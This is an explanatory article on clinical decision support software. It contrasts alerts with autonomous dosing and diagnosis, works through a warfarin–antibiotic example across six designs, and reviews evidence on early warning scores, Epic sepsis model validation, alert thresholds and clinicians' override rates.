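# Clinical decision support that alerts and software that decides: safety, accountability and evidence on deaths

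## What is the difference between software that alerts and software that decides?

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or advice during care. It mostly runs inside the electronic health record, where doctors also order drugs and tests. A typical product compares a new prescription with the patient's other drugs and shows a warning if two interact. The doctor then decides what to do. An autonomous system instead renews a prescription, makes a diagnosis or changes a dose, and the result takes effect without a clinician's decision on the individual case.

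The first decision support systems are more than 40 years old, according to *Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2019), a primer on the US patient-safety site PSNet, and the term has since broadened. *Definitions and Uses*, by Douthit, Richesson and colleagues, includes dashboards, documentation templates and order sets (bundles of orders that a doctor can place together). An alert is another type of decision support, a message that draws a clinician's attention to a risk and leaves the action to that clinician.

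Alerts come in two main kinds. The first appears when a clinician enters an order. Davis (2005), in *Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems*, describes a primary-care system that used fixed rules to alert doctors while they were writing a prescription if the drug could cause one of five harms, such as liver damage or a dangerous potassium level. The doctor could proceed, revise the order, stop it or ask for more tests. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review of 69 studies, found that most medication alerts check a drug against a laboratory result, the drug's normal dose range, another drug or the patient's condition.

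The other kind monitors patients continuously, whether or not anyone is placing an order. A simple version sends a message to a clinician's phone when a blood test comes back at a critical value. *Comparison of warfarin therapy clinical outcomes* examined this arrangement. More complex versions look for deterioration, which means that a hospital patient is getting worse and heading towards intensive care, cardiac arrest or death. They usually rely on an early warning score, which uses vital signs and other data to estimate the risk of deterioration. An order alert reaches a doctor who is already at the screen and about to act on that patient's care, whereas a monitoring alert may reach a nurse who is busy with someone else and is useful only if she interrupts that work to respond.

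Software that alerts and software that decides can both use either fixed rules, which people write in advance, or machine learning, in which a model derives its estimates from the records of past patients. Most drug-interaction alerts use fixed rules. The choice of method doesn't determine how much the software does on its own. A machine-learning model might only colour an icon, even though a fixed rule can change a dose without human involvement.

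### One prescription, six designs

Warfarin slows blood clotting. People with an irregular heartbeat or an artificial heart valve, for example, take it to prevent clots and strokes. Too little risks clots and too much risks bleeding, so clinicians check its effect with a blood test, the international normalised ratio (INR). A higher INR means slower clotting, and a common target is 2 to 3.

The antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole strengthens warfarin, probably in two ways. Vega, Smith and colleagues (2023) explain in *Warfarin and Antibiotics* that it inhibits a liver enzyme that breaks warfarin down and disrupts the gut bacteria that make vitamin K, which the body needs for clotting. In one study they reviewed, warfarin users aged 65 or older had 2.7 times the odds of a hospital stay for bleeding with the antibiotic. In another, the added risk of bleeding in the gut peaked six to ten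 days after the antibiotic and had largely faded by days 16 to 20.

So the danger takes days to build, and a blood test in the meantime can still reveal it. The combination can also be appropriate, because some patients need this antibiotic. For them, Vega and colleagues advise close monitoring and perhaps a lower warfarin dose. Software can therefore fail this patient either by allowing the combination without monitoring or by withholding a drug he needs.

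Suppose a hospital doctor orders the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a man on long-term warfarin. All the designs below can use the same fixed rule, which fires when someone orders this antibiotic for a patient with an active warfarin prescription.

A passive display is a score or icon that a clinician sees only when looking at the record, such as a coloured icon beside warfarin in the medication list. It leaves all action to the doctor. If nobody notices the icon, the order goes through as written, and only a pharmacist or nurse who spots the drug combination can catch the error before the patient takes the drugs.

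An **interruptive alert** opens a box that the doctor must answer or dismiss before work continues. She still makes the choice, but if she walks away, the order isn't placed. This gives her a chance to catch the error when it is easiest to correct, before anyone dispenses the drug. She can also override the alert and place the order anyway. The man then has the same protection as he had with the icon: the pharmacist, the nurse and the next blood test.

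A **hard stop** blocks the order, so the clinician cannot simply dismiss it. Two University of Pennsylvania hospitals built a fixed-rule alert that came close to a hard stop for these two drugs. Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, reproduce its message, which called the combination "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. A prescriber could get round it by telephoning the pharmacist or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that mostly strikes people with weak immune systems. If nobody responds to a block like this, the patient goes without the drug. He is very unlikely to receive the dangerous combination, but it becomes easier to leave him without a drug he needs and harder to notice the omission, because a pharmacist cannot query an order that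 never arrived. The hospitals' ethics board ended the trial of this alert early because treatment was delayed in four patients.

**Pre-filled order awaiting a signature.** Here the antibiotic order goes through, and the software drafts two more: a smaller warfarin dose and an INR test in three days. The drafts take effect only if the doctor signs them. If she does not, the man takes the antibiotic with his full warfarin dose. Requiring her signature can stop a bad draft. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined a fixed-rule alert on high blood pressure in kidney disease that came with an order already ticked. Doctors signed only about a third of the default orders they placed, apparently because they changed their minds about the rest. Some mistakes still got through. One patient wrote in to ask why the medication list included losartan, a blood-pressure drug the patient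 had never taken, and the doctor attributed the order to a misunderstanding.

**Action with a chance to veto.** At noon the software posts a notice that it will cut the evening warfarin dose by a quarter unless somebody cancels the change. If nobody responds, the dose changes, whereas a draft order has no effect until somebody signs it. To catch an error, somebody has to see the notice, understand it and object before evening.

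**Autonomous action.** The software lowers the dose itself and files a note in the record, without needing a response from anyone. The patient gets the first altered dose, right or wrong, unless the nurse who hands over the tablet questions it. Any error shows up at the next INR test. That may be tolerable for warfarin, because a small change works slowly and a clinician can reverse it, but it would be much less tolerable for a drug that acts within minutes.

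### Two published classifications

The best-known engineering ranking of designs like these comes from *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which splits any task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A machine can do much of one function and little of another. The paper rates the last two functions on a scale from 1, where the human does everything, to 10, where the machine acts regardless of the human. *Automation*, a 2003 chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human-factors standard, describes the ten levels in plain words.

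The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the codes US doctors use to report their services for payment. Its *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, sorts software into three categories by output. The categories cover both fixed-rule programs and machine learning.

- *Assistive* software provides clinically relevant data without deriving a score or category and without drawing a conclusion.
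- *Augmentative* software derives something new from the data, such as a risk score, but leaves the interpretation to the physician.
- *Autonomous* software produces its own interpretation, with no physician involved between input and output. At Level I it recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a physician must accept or reject the recommendation. At Level II it allows a reasonable opportunity to cancel the action beforehand. At Level III it starts the action, which continues unless a physician intervenes.

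The AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* reports that the panel that keeps the codes had classified 43 of them under this scheme by mid-2026, in fields that include cardiology and insulin dosing. No one bills separately for drug-interaction alerts, so the right-hand column of the table is an interpretation of the AMA's wording and not a ruling.

| Design in the warfarin case | Level of automation, 1 to 10 | Closest AMA category |
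|---|---|---|
| Passive display | 1: no help with choosing an action | Assistive; augmentative if it shows a computed bleeding risk |
| Interruptive alert | 1 if it only warns; 2, 3 or 4 if it offers all the options, a few, or one | Assistive or augmentative; autonomous Level I if it recommends a specific change |
| Hard stop | 4 for its advice; no level fits the block | Autonomous Level I for its advice; no category fits the block |
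| Pre-filled order | 5: acts once the user approves | Autonomous Level I |
| Action with a chance to veto | 6: allows limited time to veto | Autonomous Level II |
| Autonomous action | 7 to 10: acts, then informs the user always, on request, if the system is set to, or never | Autonomous Level III |

The hard stop fits neither scheme well, because both rank software by how much it does for the user, and a hard stop prevents the user from doing something. It takes the form of an alert but contains a small decision, since the block takes effect before any clinician has considered the patient. The FAA's standard covers this in a separate rule that automation should not be able to veto the actions of a user who cannot override it, unless there is no time for the user to decide. The Pennsylvania alert formally met that rule, because it allowed overrides by telephone and had an exemption for pneumonia.

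The AMA also uses "autonomous" more broadly than the word's ordinary meaning. A Level I product can recommend stopping the antibiotic but do nothing until a doctor agrees. Under the definition at the start of this section, that is decision support, because nothing happens to the patient without a clinician's decision. Diagnostic software is harder to classify. The AMA's *Appendix S* (2025), the edition before the revision, gives a form of retinal imaging as its example of autonomous software. Such a program doesn't treat patients, but it does decide something, in the sense that its reading of the photograph stands without a physician's interpretation.

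### Why the line is not sharp

The doctor formally decides in every design up to the pre-filled order, but whether she does so in practice depends on her circumstances. For example, a doctor covering several wards at night might see a recommendation for 2 mg of warfarin when the dose is due in ten minutes and the patient's INR history is three screens away. She is free to refuse, but she has no practical way to work out whether she should, so the recommendation works as an instruction. According to University of York guidance on human control of AI, people can override a machine only if they have the time, knowledge and skills to do so. Similarly, the US regulator's test for decision support depends partly on whether a clinician can check the basis of the advice.

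The absence of a warning can also influence her. Suppose an outside clinic prescribed the warfarin and nobody entered it in the hospital's record. The rule has nothing to match, so no warning appears. A doctor who is used to interaction warnings may then assume the combination is safe, even though no person or program has judged it to be. As a result, she may not ask the question she would have asked without the software.

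Both situations can lead to automation bias, which is over-reliance on software. Clinicians may follow wrong advice, or fail to act because no warning came. Alert fatigue is the opposite problem, in which clinicians pay less attention to alerts after seeing many irrelevant ones. It can make an interruptive alert work something like a passive display that requires an extra click.

For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, the FAA's standard recommends that automation go no further than suggesting a preferred action, which is level 4 on the scale. This advice is harder to apply than it looks, because a suggestion leaves the doctor with ten minutes very little room for judgement. A level 6 system that gave her several hours to veto its action might leave her more.

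An essay on human control published by the National Academies objects to the whole idea of a ladder, arguing that levels of automation wrongly treat every gain in control for the machine as a loss for the person. A programmable thermostat, for example, is automatic and gives a homeowner more control over the temperature. The clinical equivalent would be a hospital's warfarin specialists setting limits on the dosing software in advance, such as no cut of more than a tenth and none without a recent INR. Those specialists exercise real control, but over a rule for all patients and not over this man's evening dose. The AMA expects something similar even at Level III, where physicians review the software's performance, typically over many interventions. In the AMA's *CPT codes offer the language to report AI-enabled health services*, Richard Frank, who co-chaired the working group behind the categories,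 goes further and says that autonomous devices will remain "under the judgment of the prudent physician" treating the individual patient. A physician can easily apply that judgement to a Level I recommendation, but can apply it to a dose the software has already changed only after the fact.

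## How does a system turn patient records into a warning?

Software takes data from the patient's record, applies a rule or a model to them and compares the result with a threshold. If the result crosses the threshold, the software sends an alert to somebody the hospital expects to respond. Any of these steps can fail, and doing the others well doesn't make up for it. For example, the medication list might leave out warfarin, or the alert might reach a nurse who is on her break.

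### Tables, points and trained models

A typical drug-interaction alert uses the simplest kind of check, a table in which each row holds a pair of drugs, a severity grade and the text of a warning. When a doctor orders the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the program pairs it with each drug the patient already takes and looks up each pair in the table. If the table has a row for this antibiotic with warfarin, and the hospital has chosen to display warnings of that grade, the warning appears. The program does not estimate how likely the patient is to bleed. It produces the same warning for a patient whose INR was 2.1 yesterday and for one whose INR is 4.8 and who bled last month, unless somebody has written those conditions into the rule.

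An early warning score adds up several measurements. Hospitals in Britain's National Health Service use one called NEWS2, which the Royal College of Physicians published in 2017. It gives each vital sign between 0 and 3 points, depending on how far the reading lies from normal. Clinicians set the bands in advance, so NEWS2 is a fixed rule even when a computer does the sum. Consider a woman two days after bowel surgery:

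| Measurement | Reading | NEWS2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 22 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 94% | 1 |
| Extra oxygen | none | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 108 | 1 |
| Pulse | 104 | 1 |
| Consciousness | alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.4 °C | 1 |
| **Total** | | **6** |

Each of these readings alone would alarm few people, but a total of 5 or 6 calls for an urgent review by a clinician trained in acute illness, with observations at least every hour. A total of 7 or more calls for an emergency assessment by a team with critical-care skills. Suppose the nurse now gives the woman oxygen and her saturation rises to 97%. She loses one point for saturation but gains two for the oxygen, so her total rises from 6 to 7. Her score worsens even though her saturation has improved, because needing oxygen is itself a sign of illness.

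Developers train a machine-learned model on the records of past patients. They divide each stay into snapshots and label each one by whether the event they want to predict, such as a transfer to intensive care, followed within a set number of hours. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights until its scores separate the two groups of snapshots as well as possible.

Much of the independent testing has concerned a model for sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Epic Systems, a US vendor of electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018 and a revised version in 2022. (Its separate Deterioration Index covers worsening of any kind.) The original is a penalised logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total to a score from 0 to 100. The revised model uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of small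 decision trees that each correct errors left by the earlier ones. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) report in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that the revised model uses 66 inputs, out of 900 candidates, and produces a new score every 15 minutes.

A model built from several hundred decision trees can capture combinations of readings that nobody thought to put into a points table, but a nurse can't check its output on paper as they can a NEWS2 total. Its score is also easy to misread as a percentage. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) note in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that a score of 60 from the revised model did not mean a 60% risk of sepsis.

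### Where to set the threshold

Somebody has to decide how high a score must go before it interrupts anyone. Take 1,000 patients on ordinary wards, of whom 20 will deteriorate, and a threshold that gives the system a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It flags 16 of the 20. It also flags a tenth of the 980 patients who will be fine, which is 98 people. Only 16 of the 114 alarms are true, a positive predictive value of 14%. The general formula is:

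positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The base rate is the share of all patients who will deteriorate, here 2%. If the system flags 80% of these patients and has 90% specificity, the share of its alarms that are correct is 0.016 ÷ (0.016 + 0.098), or about 14%. Most alarms are false because patients who will not deteriorate outnumber those who will by 49 to 1, so even the 10% of them flagged by mistake outnumber the patients flagged correctly.

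The hospital could choose a stricter threshold, with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 98%:

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 16 | 10 |
| False alarms | 98 | about 20 |
| Patients who deteriorate without an alarm | 4 | 10 |
| Positive predictive value | 14% | about 34% |

If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, the looser threshold's 114 alarms take 19 hours and the stricter threshold's 30 take five. Some checks will lead to unnecessary blood tests or antibiotics. With about six false alarms for every true one, staff may reasonably stop hurrying. The stricter threshold avoids most of these problems, but ten patients get worse without a warning instead of four, and automation bias can make each missed case more dangerous.

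The looser threshold finds six more patients than the stricter one but adds 78 false alarms, or 13 for each extra patient found. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a few hours' notice helps the patient and what the staff would otherwise be doing. It also depends on how common deterioration is on the ward. Where 100 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate, the looser threshold gives 80 true alarms and 90 false ones, so nearly half the alarms are right.

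Real figures can be close to the invented ones. In a preprint, Tuttle and colleagues tested the revised Epic model on 31,951 hospital stays at three Boston-area hospitals. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of stays. At a threshold of 25, which Epic recommended for a first evaluation, the model had a sensitivity of 62%, a specificity of 87.6% and a positive predictive value of 14.5%.

The same preprint shows that such figures can still make a system look more accurate than it is, because they count each patient once. A patient who stays three days gets 288 scores, and each one could set off a false alarm. When Tuttle and colleagues checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed a high score within eight hours, the positive predictive value fell to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

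The model's ability to rank patients fell as well. Researchers usually measure this with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC was 0.86 when each patient counted once and 0.62 when calculated hour by hour. Part of the gap arises because the first method treats the two groups differently, ignoring any false alarm that a septic patient set off more than eight hours before onset. Patients without sepsis also tended to go home within hours, so they had little time to set off a false alarm.

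### Why accuracy on old records can mislead

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at two o'clock. She orders blood cultures, antibiotics and a test for lactate, which rises in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. At half past two, a model that uses antibiotics as an input produces a high score. The patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at three. In the records, the model appears to have predicted sepsis half an hour early, but the doctor would have learned nothing from it because she already suspected sepsis. Researchers call this label leakage, because the inputs contain information about the answer the model is supposed to predict.

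The original Epic Sepsis Model is the best-known case. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 stays at their own hospital in 2018 and 2019 and measured an AUROC of 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the model triggered alerts on 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, so staff would have had to investigate about 38 flagged stays to find one patient whose treatment the alert might have hastened.

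Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives Singh's explanation of the difference. Epic's developers identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and set its onset at the moment a clinician intervened. Their model therefore learned to match clinicians' recognition of sepsis, even though clinicians sometimes miss it. Singh objected to this definition of sepsis but did not accuse Epic of an error in its analysis.

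Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, put the suspicion to a direct test. They took 77,582 stays at the same hospital and measured the original model three times, each time discarding more of the later scores:

| Scores that counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
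| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first order that suggested clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model did no better than guessing in the last row. The restriction matters because, in 85% of the stays with sepsis, clinicians had placed such an order before the patient met the criteria. Jenna Wiens, the study's senior researcher, said in a news release quoted by Becker's Hospital Review that she suspected some of the data encode, "perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion". Epic's spokesperson told Becker's that other organisations had studied the model in clinical settings with different workflows and published positive results for patients.

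Leakage doesn't account for the whole fall. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without using doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51. The record holds less information early in a stay, so any model will do worse then. But the Epic model's AUROC fell considerably more, as one would expect if the model had relied on the orders.

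Clinicians' behaviour can be a useful signal as well as a contaminant. The CONCERN model deliberately uses nurses' worry, estimating the risk of deterioration partly from how often they record observations. A nurse may be worried long before anyone who can change the treatment hears of it. The signal's usefulness depends on whether the person who receives the alert already has the information.

### How the revised model performs now

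Epic has since replaced the model described in the two Michigan studies. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals in total were using the revised version, while more than 100 organisations still had the original.

Their study scored the same patients with both versions, using 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The revised model had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the site, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, its positive predictive value was 13% to 26%, roughly double the original's. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, cultures or lactate, its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. In the patients it correctly flagged, the median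 warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before those orders.

This is an improvement, and it addresses the most damaging finding about the original. But the model can't give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who became septic in that hour without one, which removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. All four systems had tuned the model to their own past patients, yet the score needed to catch 60% of cases still varied from 14 at one site to 37 at another. A hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could get far more or far fewer alarms than it wanted.

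The definition of sepsis causes a further difficulty. Wong and colleagues used Sepsis-3, a standard research definition, which in their version requires organ dysfunction together with a culture and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody suspected has no culture or antibiotics, so he can't be counted as a case the model missed. The definition may also set the onset late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read vignettes drawn from eight real cases and suggested starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. A model that gives three hours' notice of that onset may be four hours behind an attentive doctor. But clinicians reading a vignette about a sick patient are more attentive than those on a busy ward, so this comparison probably understates how much a warning could help.

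Dutta and colleagues trained the revised model on local records and tested it at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. Its overall AUROC was 0.89. They write that performance did not fall significantly when they counted only scores from before clinicians recognised sepsis. Their results for cultures and antibiotics under the Sepsis-3 definition support this, but the AUROC dropped substantially, to 0.75, for scores before the first lactate order. The revised model may still have the original model's problem to a lesser degree.

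They also found that the model ranked patients best in the emergency department, less well on the wards and worst in intensive care, where nearly everyone is already at high risk. No threshold gave a positive predictive value above 50%. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that about 60% reasonably balances alert fatigue against better decisions. A hospital that uses the revised model therefore still has to plan for at least half of its alerts being false.

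### Getting the warning to somebody

Before launch, a hospital can run a model silently, scoring current patients without showing clinicians the results. Staff can check that laboratory values arrive in time, count the alerts that each threshold would have produced and compare the scores with patients' outcomes. Mass General Brigham ran its model this way for more than five months, and the Boston-area scores that Tuttle and colleagues studied also came from a silent run.

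Testing a model silently, with its alerts hidden from staff, also avoids a bias in measuring its accuracy. Once alerts go live, a doctor may respond to one by ordering a culture and antibiotics, and those orders help the patient meet the definition of sepsis. The alert then looks correct partly because somebody acted on it. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their figures, although sepsis rates at their sites did not change significantly after the revised model went live. They could not run both versions silently because the hospitals already depended on sepsis alerts for care. A silent run can't show whether staff will respond to an alert or whether patients will benefit, and an alert threshold based on it may become unsuitable when the mix of patients changes.

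The next decision is how often to repeat a warning. A score that crosses the threshold at noon will often still be above it at 12:15, so hospitals commonly suppress further alerts on the same patient for several hours. In Wong and colleagues' simulation, an eight-hour pause cut the number of alerts substantially, but the share that were correct stayed low. Suppression can also hide a correct alert. Scores often run high when patients arrive. Suppose a patient triggers a false alarm on arrival at 8 a.m. and begins to develop sepsis at 2 p.m. An eight-hour pause would hold back every alert until 4 p.m. When Tuttle and colleagues modelled such a pause, the hour-by-hour AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to guessing. Their calculation can't account for the possibility that a nurse who answered the first alert was still watching the patient. Hospitals can reduce the risk by allowing a new alert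 during the pause if the score rises sharply further.

The hospital then has to choose who receives the alert, and the right threshold depends on that choice. Replying to the 2021 findings in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic recommended a higher threshold, with fewer false positives, for attending physicians and nurses. A rapid response team, the critical-care staff who come to deteriorating patients on ordinary wards, can work through a longer list than a bedside nurse can. Too many alerts can exhaust the recipient even if some are right. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, a few weeks into the Covid-19 pandemic, after nurses said there were too many.

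The last step is the response, which should be proportionate to how well the score predicts sepsis. At the thresholds that Wong and colleagues used, a hospital would have to follow up 21 to 35 high scores to find one patient who became septic within 12 hours. The figure was four to eight for sepsis over the rest of the hospital stay. The score is not accurate enough to justify giving antibiotics to every patient with a high score, but it might justify putting them on a watchlist or asking a nurse to do a brief bedside screen. If an alert shows only that the risk is high, the recipient has to work out the cause and the remedy.

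### From a warning to a recommendation

Some researchers are now trying to recommend treatments as well as give warnings. In *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards*, Pulick, Carey and colleagues (2026) trained machine-learning models to predict which of ten lifesaving treatments a patient needs when an early warning score becomes high. The treatments include antibiotics and other antimicrobials, fluids, blood transfusion and mechanical ventilation. The score, eCART, is a model cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration that uses vital signs, laboratory results and demographics to estimate the risk of cardiac arrest, transfer to intensive care or death.

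To create the training data, doctors reviewed the charts of 3,995 patients with a high score at four US health systems and judged that 2,480 had truly deteriorated. The rest were false alarms, such as a pulse that jumped because the patient had got out of bed. The alarms were therefore right 62% of the time, far above the figures for sepsis, mainly because the reviewers counted any real deterioration. The alarms would look much less accurate if only intensive care or death counted, since 29% of the 2,480 patients went on to intensive care after the high score and 14% died in hospital.

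For each true case, the reviewers recorded which treatments would have been lifesaving, whether or not the patient had received them. The models could then learn from these judgments instead of from ordinary practice, which includes delays and mistakes. The researchers also kept treatments out of the inputs to avoid the leakage that had undermined the original sepsis model. They trained the models on data from three of the health systems and tested them on 622 patients from the fourth.

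Results varied by treatment. The average AUROC was 0.87 for drugs that correct an abnormal heart rhythm and 0.82 for transfusion, but only 0.67 for drugs that raise blood pressure or strengthen the heartbeat and 0.66 for anticoagulants. The researchers suggest that the results depend largely on whether the data show why a patient needs the treatment. A racing heart shows in the vital signs, but the signs that a patient needs a diuretic, a drug that clears excess fluid, may be on a chest X-ray that the models did not have. Among patients who weren't already receiving the treatment, where a recommendation could do the most good, the average AUROC for anticoagulants fell to 0.59.

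The score seems to turn high early enough for some treatment to start sooner. Of the 49 test patients who needed drugs to support their circulation, only six had received any before the score turned high. The share already treated was much larger for antimicrobials, at 72%, so recommending them would more often have repeated what the doctor had already done.

The study was retrospective, and no clinician acted on the recommendations. The base-rate problem is also more serious for recommendations than for warnings. Only 29 of the 622 test patients needed steroids, and the average AUROC for that treatment was 0.73. Suppose a model had 70% sensitivity and 70% specificity, which is slightly generous for that AUROC. It would recommend steroids correctly for about 20 patients and wrongly for about 178. A nurse who responds to a false warning finds that the patient is fine, whereas a clinician who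 follows a false recommendation may give a harmful treatment to someone who is probably ill. For example, a patient short of fluid and a patient with too much of it can both be breathless with a fast pulse, but the fluids that help the first may harm the second.

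## Do alerts at the moment of prescribing or treatment prevent harm?

A prescribing alert saves a life only if the doctor changes the order and the change prevents a fatal adverse drug event (an injury from a medicine). Trials show that some alerts change orders. There is much less evidence that alerts reduce adverse drug events, and almost none of it covers deaths.

An invented example shows why trials can detect changed orders more easily than prevented deaths. Suppose 10,000 alerts each warn of a drug combination that injures 2% of the patients who take it, and one injury in 20 is fatal. Without the alerts, 200 patients would be injured and 10 of them would die. If doctors change one order in ten, and every change removes the danger, the alerts prevent 1,000 risky orders, 20 injuries and one death. A trial could easily detect the changed orders, but it would need about 1.5 million alerts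 in each group to detect a fall from ten deaths to nine per 10,000 alerts.

Researchers therefore tend to count orders and infer the effect on harm. That inference depends on knowing how often a drug pair harms patients, which is unknown for many pairs. According to *Potentially clinically significant drug-drug interactions in older patients admitted to the hospital*, this gap adds to the overload of alerts and can steer doctors away from safe and effective drugs.

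### Why clinicians override most alerts

A review of 34 studies found that clinicians overrode between 55% and 98% of drug-interaction alerts. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at one Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 such alerts in 2020.

An override means only that the doctor kept the order, so these figures don't necessarily mean that the alerts failed. The most common reasons the Saudi doctors gave were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). For example, a doctor who orders trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a man on warfarin and books an INR test for three days later has overridden the alert but followed its advice. However, choosing "will monitor" from a menu takes one click, and a doctor who knows that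 a lawyer may read the override log has a motive to choose it, so we can't tell from these percentages how many doctors monitored their patients.

Two pharmacists reviewed patients' charts to judge whether a sample of 2,448 alert overrides was appropriate, in six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston in 2016 and 2017. The alerts used fixed rules from a commercial database and covered doses, allergies, interactions, kidney function and drugs unsuitable for older people. Doctors overrode 88.5% of all alerts of these types. Using criteria set in advance for each type, the pharmacists judged 81.6% of the sampled overrides appropriate.

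Many of the alerts were wrong, and following all of these would have made care worse. When a doctor switched a patient from one anticoagulant to another, the software still counted the old drug as active and warned that the two would interact. Other alerts warned against acetaminophen because the record listed an allergy to a combination product, such as oxycodone with acetaminophen.

When the patient received the drug, definite or possible adverse drug events followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 of every 100 appropriate ones (odds ratio 6.14, 95% confidence interval 4.63 to 7.71). But appropriate overrides were much more common, so these rates imply that about 43 of the 56 events followed overrides that the pharmacists had judged appropriate.

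The sixfold figure doesn't mean that obeying the alerts would have prevented most of the harm. Reviewers considered only four of the 56 events definitely due to the drug. In 36, the event was a prolonged QT interval, a change on the heart tracing that raises the risk of a dangerous rhythm but that the patient may never feel. The patient's QT interval before the order was also one of the criteria for judging the override, so a patient who already had a long interval was more likely both to have the override judged inappropriate and to be counted as harmed, whatever the new drug did. One patient, who had a very long interval on admission, had a cardiac arrest after an override and died a few days later. The reviewers considered the drug combination a possible cause.

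A hospital can't judge its alerts by the override rate alone, since a rate of 90% could mean that doctors are dismissing irrelevant alerts or that they are dismissing all alerts out of habit, which is known as alert fatigue. Brigham and Women's Hospital had spent years tuning the alerts in its own record system before it moved to a commercial one in 2015. The number of alerts then rose about fivefold, and override rates rose for some types. The extra alerts may not be the only reason for the higher override rates, because the new system also displayed alerts when the doctor signed an order rather than when she began it. Doctors were still reading some alerts, since they overrode only 2.3% of the warnings about drugs unsuitable for older patients. The researchers suspected that these warnings were the most specific to the patient.

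### Changing the content, number and force of alerts

Adding the patient's own data to an alert ought to help if the problem is irrelevance. Duke, Li and Dexter tested this in a randomised trial of 1,029 outpatient physicians, published in 2013. The trial used fixed-rule alerts about drug pairs that can raise blood potassium to a dangerous level. One group of physicians saw the ordinary alert, and the other saw the same alert with the patient's latest results for potassium and creatinine, a measure of kidney function.

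Adding laboratory values to the alerts made no difference for high-risk patients, for whom the values should have mattered most. When patients' results already put them at high risk, physicians followed 15.3% of the alerts with laboratory values and 16.8% of the ordinary ones. For patients at normal risk, they followed 14.6% and 18.6% respectively, which may be reasonable if the results reassured them. Their response to the high-risk alerts is harder to justify. Perhaps many physicians closed the alerts without reading them, in which case better wording could not have influenced them.

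The same kind of information can have more effect when it is shown to pharmacists. *The evidence for the effectiveness of safety alerts*, a review of alerts that pharmacists see when they enter a prescription, describes a randomised trial of alerts that used fixed rules to check drugs against laboratory results. Under usual care, 49% of 3,796 patient-drug combinations involved a wrong dose or a drug that the patient should have avoided, compared with 33% of 3,639 with the alerts. This is a large fall in medication errors, but the trial's main measure did not show how many of those errors would have injured anyone.

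Hospitals can also make serious alerts stand out. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* describes Paterno and colleagues' comparison of two hospitals with computerised drug interaction checks. Doctors accepted all of the most severe alerts at the hospital that graded its alerts by severity, and 34% at the hospital that did not. The comparison was not randomised, though, and acceptance of exactly 100% may mean that doctors at the first hospital could not refuse these alerts.

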